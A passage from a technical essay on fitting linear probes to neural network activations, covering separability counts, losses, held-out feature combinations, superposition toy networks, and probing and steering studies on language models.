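where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. For n up to d + 1 this equals 2ⁿ, which is every labelling. At n = 2(d + 1) it is exactly half of them, and in high dimensions the change around that point is abrupt. With d = 1,000, a hyperplane separates more than 99.999 per cent of the labellings of 1,800 points, half of those of 2,002 points and about 0.001 per cent of those of 2,200. Zero training error on 1,800 examples is therefore no evidence that the activations represent the feature. Refitting the probe with shuffled labels is a simple check, since it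 will usually separate those too.

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points with special alignments admit fewer separable labellings, and the states of the model x = Φz have many such alignments. In the running example, (0, 1), (1, 1) and (11, 1) lie on a line, so the five states have 20 separable labellings out of 32, while five points in general position in the plane have 22. In any number of dimensions, the empty state, feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and both together form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If the activations occupy only an r-dimensional subspace, the count uses r instead of d, according to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020). Real activations also vary with everything else in the text, so exact alignments are unlikely, and a small sample will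 usually be separable.

Separating more than 2(d + 1) examples is evidence that the labels are not random, but it does not determine how the probe will classify new examples. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training examples put it on the active side and others put it on the inactive side. He assumes that the points are in general position and that every separable labelling is equally likely. The probability that a new point is ambiguous is then N(n, d − 1)/N(n, d). In high dimensions, this probability stays close to 1 until n reaches 2d, and then falls as about 1/(n/d − 1). With ten examples per dimension, about 11 per cent of new points are still ambiguous. Cover's analysis leaves out two tendencies that help in practice. Examples of one class tend to cluster, and training tends to put the boundary midway between the classes.

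### When the losses agree

The choice of loss matters less when the sample is small relative to d. If the n training activations are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most d, a linear probe can match the label, +1 or −1, on every example. Minimizing squared loss then also gives a probe with no training errors. Of the many weight vectors that fit the labels exactly, gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, finds the shortest, known as the minimum-norm fit. On separable data, gradient descent on logistic loss instead converges to the direction with the largest margin.

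The minimum-norm fit and the hard-margin solution are the same exactly when every training example lies on the margin. For scores without an intercept, *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) expresses this condition using the matrix K of inner products between the training activations. The minimum-norm fit is w = Σ β_i x_i, where β = K⁻¹y and y lists the labels. It gives every example ys = 1, so it meets the hard-margin constraints. The hard-margin solution must also be a combination of the y_i x_i with no negative coefficients, so the minimum-norm fit is the hard-margin solution if y_i β_i ≥ 0 for every example.

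An equivalent test leaves out each example in turn and computes the minimum-norm fit to the other n − 1. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) shows that every example lies on the margin when this fit always gives the omitted example a value of ys below 1. If the value is above 1, squared loss lowers it to 1, whereas the largest-margin solution does not.

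This test also indicates how many dimensions are needed. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. The squared length of the minimum-norm weight vector is then about n/d, so the score of an omitted example is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/d). The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is below 1 when

d > 2n ln n.

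Ardeshir and colleagues prove that the transition happens at this point for Gaussian activations, and find the same threshold in experiments with many other distributions. With 4,096 dimensions, the two fits coincide up to about 350 examples. Coinciding at 1,000 examples would require about 13,800 dimensions.

The fits may differ little well before the threshold. Hsu and colleagues quote an estimate that, for Gaussian data with ten dimensions per example, about 99.8 per cent of examples already lie on the margin. Unequal variances make it harder for the fits to coincide. The guarantee then replaces d with an effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If one direction carries 1 per cent of the variance, the effective dimension is at most 100.

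Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, point out that with this many dimensions, many false patterns also fit a limited training set. The minimum-norm fit spreads its weight over the true pattern and the false ones. It can still classify new examples well if the true pattern contributes more to the score than the false ones. But since all the losses produce the same mixture, comparing probes trained with different losses will not reveal the false patterns.

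### Leaving two states out of the running example

Suppose the training data for feature 1 lacks the states in which feature 1 or feature 3 is active alone. Three states remain. Feature 1 is inactive at (0, 0), which makes up half of the sample, and active at (1, 1) and (11, 1), which make up a quarter each. These are d + 1 = 3 points in general position, so a probe could fit any labels on them. Features 1 and 3 are active in the same training states, so the labels for feature 1 are equally correct for feature 3.

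The nearest active state to (0, 0) is (1, 1). The largest-margin boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Both omitted states, (0, 1) and (1, 0), lie on this line. With logistic, hinge or squared hinge loss, training on all five states with a vanishing penalty leads to the exact rule "first coordinate above 1/2". Without these two states, the three losses share a limit that does not classify either one.

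In practice, details of the fit decide the matter. The table gives the scores of the omitted states, with the threshold at 0.

| Fit to the three states | (0, 1), inactive | (1, 0), active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, no penalty | 1 | −1 | both wrong |
| Hinge, λ up to 0.25 | 0 | 0 | both on the boundary |
| Squared hinge, λ = 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.04 | (1, 0) missed |
| Logistic, λ approaching 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 | (1, 0) missed |
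| Logistic, gradient descent from zero with small steps | about −0.1 | about 0.1 | both right |

Squared loss fits the three labels exactly with the score 2x₂ − 1, so it recovers feature 3 instead of feature 1. The penalised logistic probe gives both omitted states a negative score because (0, 0) is twice as common in training as (1, 1), which moves the boundary towards (1, 1).

Gradient descent classifies both omitted states correctly by luck. Early in training, the state (11, 1) increases the first weight more than the second, and the difference never disappears. If the direction of feature 2 were (0, 10) instead of (10, 0), that state would be (1, 11) and the second weight would end up larger. The probe would then misclassify both omitted states, although the rule "first coordinate above 1/2" would still recover feature 1 exactly.

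The useful additional examples are those in which feature 1 or feature 3 occurs without the other, rather than more examples of the same three states. Adding either omitted state, correctly labelled, moves the largest-margin boundary to x₁ = 1/2, which also classifies the other omitted state correctly. The squared-loss probe still misclassifies both omitted states when (1, 0) is added to the sample in its original proportion.

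Adding one state to the sample is enough for the largest-margin probe to recover the feature, but not for every probe with zero training error. If the sample includes (1, 0) but not (0, 1), the score 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 has zero hinge loss and still classifies (0, 1) as active. Linear programming can detect this ambiguity before the activation is labelled. The test adds the activation to the training set, once as active and once as inactive, and checks whether each version is linearly separable. If both are, probes with zero training error can classify the activation either way, and it is worth labelling.

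### An experiment with held-out combinations

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) test probes on combinations of features that are missing from the training data. Exactly k of the features, which they call latents, are active on each input, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random Gaussian matrix, with each row scaled to length 1, maps the latents to fewer dimensions. The probe must decide whether the first latent is above 1/2.

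When the first latent is active in a training input, all the other active latents come from the first half of the list. When it is inactive, the active latents can come from anywhere in the list. In the held-out inputs, the first latent is active and all the other active latents come from the second half.

The linear probe is fitted in two stages. Ridge regression first predicts the strength of every latent from the activation, then a logistic classifier predicts the label from these estimates. Both stages are linear, so they combine into a single weight vector and intercept.

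The comparison method, sparse coding, takes each activation separately and searches for a small set of latent strengths that reproduces it. It minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of absolute strengths. An "oracle" version is given the true matrix, while another version learns the matrix from unlabelled activations. Both then use the same kind of logistic classifier as the probe.

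On new inputs with familiar combinations, most methods were accurate once there were enough dimensions. On held-out combinations, where guessing gives about 50 per cent, the differences were large:

- The oracle was about 97 per cent accurate for every number of latents from 50 to 10,000.
- With up to 500 latents, sparse coding with a learned matrix reached 92 per cent and the linear probe 83 per cent. With more latents, learning the matrix became harder and the probe did better.
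- In a separate experiment with 100 latents, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, sparse coding with a learned matrix reached 88 per cent and the linear probe 68 per cent once there were at least 1,000 training examples.
- With 1,000 latents, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 as more latents were active at once, while the oracle's stayed near 1.

The paper also emphasises that the correlation between the ridge estimates and the true strengths fell to 0.07 with 10,000 latents. This correlation measures value recovery, which linear scores cannot achieve under superposition, however well they separate the classes. The AUROC on held-out combinations was still about 0.93 at that size. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so some of the probe's errors may come from a threshold that does not suit the new combinations. Comparing AUROC with accuracy is only suggestive here, because the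 paper computes AUROC from a single ridge estimate and accuracy from the logistic classifier.

The experiments also cover sparse autoencoders. The published abstract by Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributes the autoencoders' failures to the encoder, which has to infer the latents in a single pass, but the corrected version of the paper attributes them to the learned directions. The linear probe uses neither the encoder nor these directions, so the change does not affect its results.

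### No exact probe, or one that the fit missed?

For the target in these experiments, no linear probe is exact over all combinations of latents. The first latent can be just above 1/2 in one input and just below it in another, so even slight interference from other latents could reverse the order of the probe's outputs. An exact probe's weight vector would have to be orthogonal to the direction of every other latent. With random directions and more latents than dimensions, the other directions span the whole space, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.

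Barin-Pacela and colleagues work through a small case with three latents in two dimensions. Training covers latents 1 and 2 together and latents 2 and 3 together, and the test pairs 1 with 3. A boundary for latent 1 ignores another latent only if it runs parallel to that latent's direction. Each pair containing latent 1 therefore has its own exact line, and no line is exact for both. If the directions of latents 2 and 3 are each 120 degrees from that of latent 1, and half as long, the line that is perfect in training is 75 per cent accurate on the new pair, and all its errors are misses. That line is the only one that makes no errors in training, so no choice of surrogate loss would help.

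This result depends on the graded target. If the same three latents were each fully on or fully off, a threshold on the first coordinate would recover latent 1 whenever at most two were active, as in the earlier 120-degree code. The experiments therefore do not show that linear probes cannot detect on/off features in superposition.

The missing combinations can cause a probe to fail even without superposition. Suppose that 100 on/off features have perpendicular directions of length 1, so each has a trivial exact probe, and that ten are active at a time under the same training restrictions. The difference-of-means direction for feature 1 then gives a weight of 1 to feature 1, about 0.08 to each other feature in the first half and about −0.10 to each feature in the second half. A held-out state with feature 1 and nine second-half features active scores 1 − 9 × 0.10 ≈ 0.1. A state with feature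 1 inactive and ten other first-half features active scores about 0.8, so no threshold is exact. Minimising unpenalised squared loss would give the exact probe here, because the feature's value is a linear function of the activation. In superposition it is not, so using the features that accompany feature 1 in training as evidence can also reduce squared loss.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a probe trained on all the combinations, which would separate the two causes of error. The earlier leverage formula gives a rough estimate of that accuracy for 100 latents in 47 dimensions. The average leverage is 0.47, so with the signal scaled to 1, the smallest possible sum of squared interferences is 1/0.47 − 1 ≈ 1.13, spread over the 99 other latents. Nine other active latents with random strengths then produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the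 interference is roughly Gaussian, it puts the score on the wrong side of the threshold for about 15 per cent of held-out inputs, so a linear probe trained on all combinations should be about 85 per cent accurate on them. The fitted probe is 68 per cent accurate and the oracle 97 per cent. By this estimate, more than half of the gap between them comes from the missing combinations, and the rest from the limits of a linear readout.

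## Fitted probes in trained networks

The experiment with held-out combinations had no perfect linear probe to compare with. Small trained networks allow a better comparison. A linear output layer is already a set of linear probes, one for each output, so probes fitted to the same activations should be able to match it.

Borobia and colleagues made this comparison within a collection of 400 small networks, 120 of them untrained controls. Each network has m inputs, d neurons and m outputs, with m equal to 2d or 4d. During training, each input is active with a probability of 1 or 2 per cent. An active input takes a random value between −1 and 1, and an inactive one is 0. Each output should equal the ReLU of its input, which is the input itself if positive and 0 otherwise. The neurons also apply a ReLU. For the tests, the researchers set every input to 0 or 1. The neurons then receive Φz and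 produce the activation x = ReLU(Φz), from which the output layer computes one linear score per feature.

### The network's loss and the probe's loss

A network's training loss shapes Φ and the output layer, while a probe's loss matters only after training, when Φ is fixed. L² training minimises the mean squared error of the network's outputs, and L⁴ training minimises the mean fourth power of the error. Borobia and colleagues fitted the same kinds of probes to networks trained each way.

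In networks with m = 2d and 50 to 400 neurons, the average squared interference after L² training was 19 to 32 times the lower bound for codes of that size, even with the best linear readout of Φz. After L⁴ training, it was within 0.1 per cent of the bound. In the L² networks, neither the output layer nor the fitted probes reliably identified the active feature when only one was active.

A small calculation suggests why. Two outputs with errors of 1 and 0 have a mean squared error of 0.50, and two outputs with errors of 0.7 each have 0.49. Squared error is therefore almost the same whether a probe misses one feature or recovers both moderately well. The mean fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.24, so L⁴ training strongly favors equal errors.

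Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained networks on the same task with 50 neurons and 100 features. Under L² loss, the network learned half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the rest. Under L⁴ loss, it learned all 100 about equally well. They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 for L² and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, so the even learning is not specific to L⁴. They measured the error of the network's outputs and did not fit probes.

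Borobia and colleagues' figures fit the same explanation. Suppose a network computes half of the features perfectly and always outputs 0 for the others. Each ignored feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs and positive on half of those, where its mean square is 1/3. The mean squared error over all outputs would be ½ × 0.01 × ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.00083, the value they measured for L² networks with 50 neurons. The L⁴ networks had a higher squared error, 0.0012, although their features were much easier to read.

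L² training produced some features that are very easy to read linearly and others that are nearly impossible to read. The frontier (the number of active features at which a feature stops being separable) is about 1 only for the worst feature. The best feature in the 50-neuron networks has a leverage of 0.994, so the squared interferences of its calibrated pseudoinverse probe sum to 1/0.994 − 1 ≈ 0.006. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their absolute values sum to at most about 0.8. This is below 1, so a threshold on Φz recovers that feature however many others are active.

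The advantage of L⁴ training over a random code, measured by the worst feature's frontier, peaks at 1.8 active features with 200 neurons and falls to 1.6 with 400. Borobia and colleagues trained every network for 50,000 steps, so the largest ones may have needed more training.

Training the output layer alone cannot improve the frontier, which depends only on Φ. In another set of networks, Φ was random and frozen, and only the output layer was trained. That layer ended with almost twice the smallest possible interference, but its training loss was less than a quarter of the pseudoinverse's, so the layer that did best at the task was not the one with the least interference. When both layers were trained together under L⁴ loss, the output layer came within 3 per cent of the least interference and also did far better than the pseudoinverse at the task.

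### Fitted probes against the network's own output layer

The probes minimised squared, logistic or squared hinge loss on 8,192 training states, with six penalty strengths for each loss. No combination of active features appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The fairest comparison gave both sides the same activation, ReLU(Φz), and one threshold for all features, chosen on validation states.

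For each fitted probe, Borobia and colleagues plotted the share of validation states in which the probe classified every feature correctly, as a function of the number of active features. They kept the probe with the largest area under this curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then compared this probe with the output layer on the test states, using the same area and a coarser measure, the largest number of active features up to which a decoder classifies every feature correctly in at least 95 per cent of states.

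The table gives the output layer's lead over the selected probe in L⁴ networks with m = 2d.

| Neurons | Lead in active features | Lead in area, test | Lead in area, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.070 | 0.072 |

The last column comes from scoring the network's own output layer on the objective used to select the probe. The output layer scored higher than the selected probe in all 80 L⁴ networks with at least 100 neurons, including some with m = 4d or more frequent features. The selected probe also scored lower on the validation states, so overfitting to those states does not explain the difference.

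In the L² networks both decoders failed, and the lead was almost zero. In the untrained networks the fitted probe outperformed the readout by 1.0 to 2.6 active features. Borobia and colleagues use that result to show that their procedure does not automatically favour the network. The result is weaker evidence that the procedure finds good probes, because the readout was the pseudoinverse of Φ, which is suited to decoding Φz rather than ReLU(Φz).

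The form of the trained code may explain why the ReLU does so much less damage there. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's L⁴ network, each feature sends a large positive input, about 0.34, to between five and seven neurons and a small negative one, about −0.02, to the others. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes only the small negative inputs. In a random code, about half the inputs are negative, and these are as large as the positive ones. Consistent with this, Borobia and colleagues found that probes reading Φz beat the output layer by 2.5 to 10.9 active features in untrained networks, but by at most about a quarter of a feature in L⁴ networks.

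The comparison was also sensitive to the threshold. An earlier version of the paper searched for a threshold among quantiles of the validation scores and never tried the default of 1/2, which lowered the network's measured recovery by up to five active features at 400 neurons. Because of this error, the researchers reported that the two measures of recovery disagreed and that the ReLU discarded a lot of readable information in trained networks. They withdrew both claims after correcting the search.

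### What the missed map implies

The output layer applies a linear map to x, and a fitted probe can be any linear map of x plus an intercept. Every one of these networks therefore has a possible probe as good as its output layer. When the fitted probe does worse than the output layer, the difference is due to the fitting procedure rather than the limits of linear maps.

The selection step could only choose among the probes it was given, so the shortfall arose when those probes were fitted. Borobia and colleagues say that the optimiser and the grid of penalties may have been too coarse, or that the map that minimises the surrogate loss may differ from the one that recovers the most states.

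The number of training states may be a third reason for the shortfall. Suppose four features are active in an average training state. With 100 features, each is active in about 330 of the 8,192 states, and its probe has 51 parameters. With 800 features, each is active in only about 40 states, and its probe has 401 parameters. A fixed penalty also has a greater effect on probes for rarer features. Both effects grow with width, as the shortfall does.

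Borobia and colleagues propose restarting the fit from the network's own weights, but they have not reported the result. They would blame a coarse search if the fit stayed at those weights, and the loss if it moved away and recovered fewer states. But the penalised objectives are convex, and a fit run to convergence reaches the same weights from any starting point. Moving away would therefore show only that the network's map does not minimise that objective, with that penalty, on those 8,192 states. Repeating the fit with many more states and lighter penalties would help separate the effect of the loss from those of the sample and the penalty.

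### Logistic and difference-of-means probes on language models

For most features of a language model, nobody has an exact map to compare with, so researchers compare probes by their accuracy on new examples. Gao and colleagues did this for six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used six datasets with binary labels, including film-review sentiment, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. At every layer, they fitted probes to the activation at the last token of the text.

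They compared their tuned logistic probe, RAPTOR, with four other methods: the same kind of probe with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples; the difference-of-means probe with its usual midpoint threshold; GCS, which models a concept as a distribution over directions; and xRFM, a nonlinear method. The table gives accuracy averaged over models, datasets and five random data splits.

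| Method | Average over layers | Layer chosen by validation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned penalty | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| xRFM | 81.9% | 86.4% |
| GCS | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Difference of means | 74.7% | 82.7% |

Tuning the penalty without changing the loss improved the logistic probe by 3 to 4 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the tuned probe and the nonlinear method. Comparing two losses at a default penalty may therefore mostly measure how well that default suits each loss.

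The gaps between methods varied a good deal across datasets. On Cities, every method was at least 97.9 per cent accurate at its chosen layer. On sarcastic headlines, the tuned logistic probe reached 90.9 per cent in the smallest Qwen model, and the difference of means reached 82.7 per cent. On Common, where no method exceeded 76 per cent, the difference of means beat the fixed-penalty logistic probe at the chosen layer in all six models. Too light a penalty would explain this. It makes the logistic probe depend mostly on the few examples nearest the boundary, some of which may be mislabelled or unusual, while the class means use all the examples equally.

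These results do not show whether the difference-of-means probe loses accuracy through its direction or its threshold. The midpoint threshold can fail even when the direction orders every state correctly, as happened for feature 1 in the running example. Refitting the threshold on validation data, or comparing AUROC as well as accuracy, would separate threshold errors from direction errors. The methods also differed in their coordinates, since the logistic probes used standardised activations and the difference of means used the original ones.

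### Stable directions and accurate ones

Gao and colleagues measured how much a probe's direction changes with its training data. For three of the models, they refitted each probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples, and computed the absolute cosine between every pair of the resulting directions. Averaged over layers, the median cosine was 0.90 (about 26 degrees) for the tuned logistic probe and 0.81 (about 36 degrees) for the fixed-penalty one. Any two of the reduced training sets share about 80 per cent of their examples, so probes fitted to separate samples would probably differ more.

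The difference of means and GCS were more stable on average than the tuned logistic probe but less accurate. Gao and colleagues' own theory does not predict this combination. They analyse penalised logistic regression on Gaussian activations with the same variance in every direction, where the labels follow a logistic model with a true weight vector. With many examples and dimensions, the fitted vector has a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it. Let r = α/σ. The accuracy depends on the penalty only through r. The cosine between the fitted and true directions is

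r/√(1 + r²),

and the cosine between fits to two independent samples is about r²/(1 + r²). All three rise with r, so in this model the penalty that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one.

On real activations, a method can consistently find a direction that is not the best for classification. The difference of means, for example, includes the directions of features that co-occur with the intended one, and more data makes the estimate more stable without removing them. A high cosine similarity between repeated fits is therefore evidence of low sampling noise but does not establish that the direction belongs to the intended feature.

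Two probes with equal accuracy can also have different directions. In the running example, every weight vector within 45 degrees of the first axis gives an exact probe for feature 1 with a suitable threshold, so two exact probes can be almost perpendicular. The labels determine how an exact probe classifies the states that occur, but they often do not determine its weight vector. The differences in direction matter when new combinations of features appear or when someone uses the direction to change the model.

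### Reading a direction and writing with it

Researchers often steer a model by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector w to the model's activations. If the activations follow x = Φz, turning feature i on means adding φ_i. But the probe has to respond to φ_i while responding little to the other features' directions, so w and φ_i point in the same direction only in special cases.

When features are independent, the difference between the class means equals φ_i, so it is the right direction for steering even if another weight vector classifies more accurately.

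In the running example, the squared-loss weights for feature 1 are (0.043, 0.401), while the difference of means is (5, 0.6), which is much closer in direction to φ1 = (1, 0). If we start from the empty state and move along the squared-loss weights until the probe's score reaches 1, the activation becomes about (0.21, 1.99), roughly twice the direction of feature 3. The probe's score then indicates that the steering succeeded, but the exact rule "first coordinate above 1/2" still classifies feature 1 as inactive.

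Gao and colleagues' main test of steering is nearly guaranteed to succeed, whether or not the rest of the model responds to the change. Adding α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ raises the probe's score by exactly α‖w‖, and they choose α so that the predicted probability reaches 0.9999 or 0.0001. They report a success rate of 100 per cent for all four datasets in both directions.

A language model also judged generated continuations of 100 neutral prompts about films, with each prompt run three times. Among the valid outputs, steering with the tuned logistic direction produced the intended sentiment more strongly than steering with GCS, at similar quality. This is better evidence because the judge did not use the probe's score. But a vector that changes the output's sentiment may do so by adding several related features at once.

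### Readable features that the model may not use

Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a layer represents a feature linearly from the claim that the model uses that representation. A probe can support the first claim because it tests whether the activation predicts the label. It doesn't test the second, which depends on what later layers do with the activation.

In the untrained networks of Borobia and colleagues, fitted probes recovered the whole active set even when more features were active than the network's own readout could handle. The activation therefore contained linearly readable information that the readout did not use. Similarly, an accurate probe on a language model could be reading information that later layers do not use, or a feature that just occurs alongside the one they do use.

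Testing use requires an intervention on the activation and a prediction of how the output should change. Lee and colleagues describe one method, distributed alignment search, that exchanges part of the activation between two inputs. If v is a unit vector, x_b the activation being changed and x_s the activation from the other input, the simplest version replaces x_b with

x_b + (v·x_s − v·x_b)v.

The new activation has the other input's value along v and is otherwise unchanged. If v carries the feature and the model uses it, the output should change as it would if only that feature had changed. The value along v comes from a real input, so this intervention is less likely than a large steering vector to push that coordinate outside its normal range, but it can still create a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

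### When a probe finds nothing

Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented if some weight matrix and intercept keep the expected loss below a chosen tolerance. Each claim of linear representation applies to a particular model, layer, feature definition and input distribution. One successful probe establishes the claim, provided its accuracy holds on new examples. A failed probe rules out only one choice of weights and intercept, and the L⁴ networks show that a standard fitting procedure can miss a better one.

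A probe may also fail because of the layer it reads or how the researcher defined the feature, as with the discs in the Othello network. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer language model in which probes for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer. They also describe relations that a model has learned well but that no good linear map seems to capture. For example, earlier researchers found such a map from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their chief executives. It would have been a mistake to conclude that the model had not learned who ran each company.

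A linear programme can give stronger evidence against a linear readout by proving that the labelled activations are not separable. One wrong label may be enough to make them inseparable, so this evidence is convincing only if the labels are reliable. The test also has little power with fewer than about two examples per dimension.

A researcher can also check the fitting procedure on a feature whose linear readout is known. Language models have such features at the last layer, where the score of each possible next word is the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector for that word. The property "the model scores 'yes' above 'no'" therefore has an exact linear probe, with a threshold of 0 and a weight vector equal to the vector for "yes" minus the vector for "no". If a probe fitted to labelled examples of this property does badly, the fitting procedure is at fault, and its failures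 on other features at that layer are weak evidence that those features are absent.
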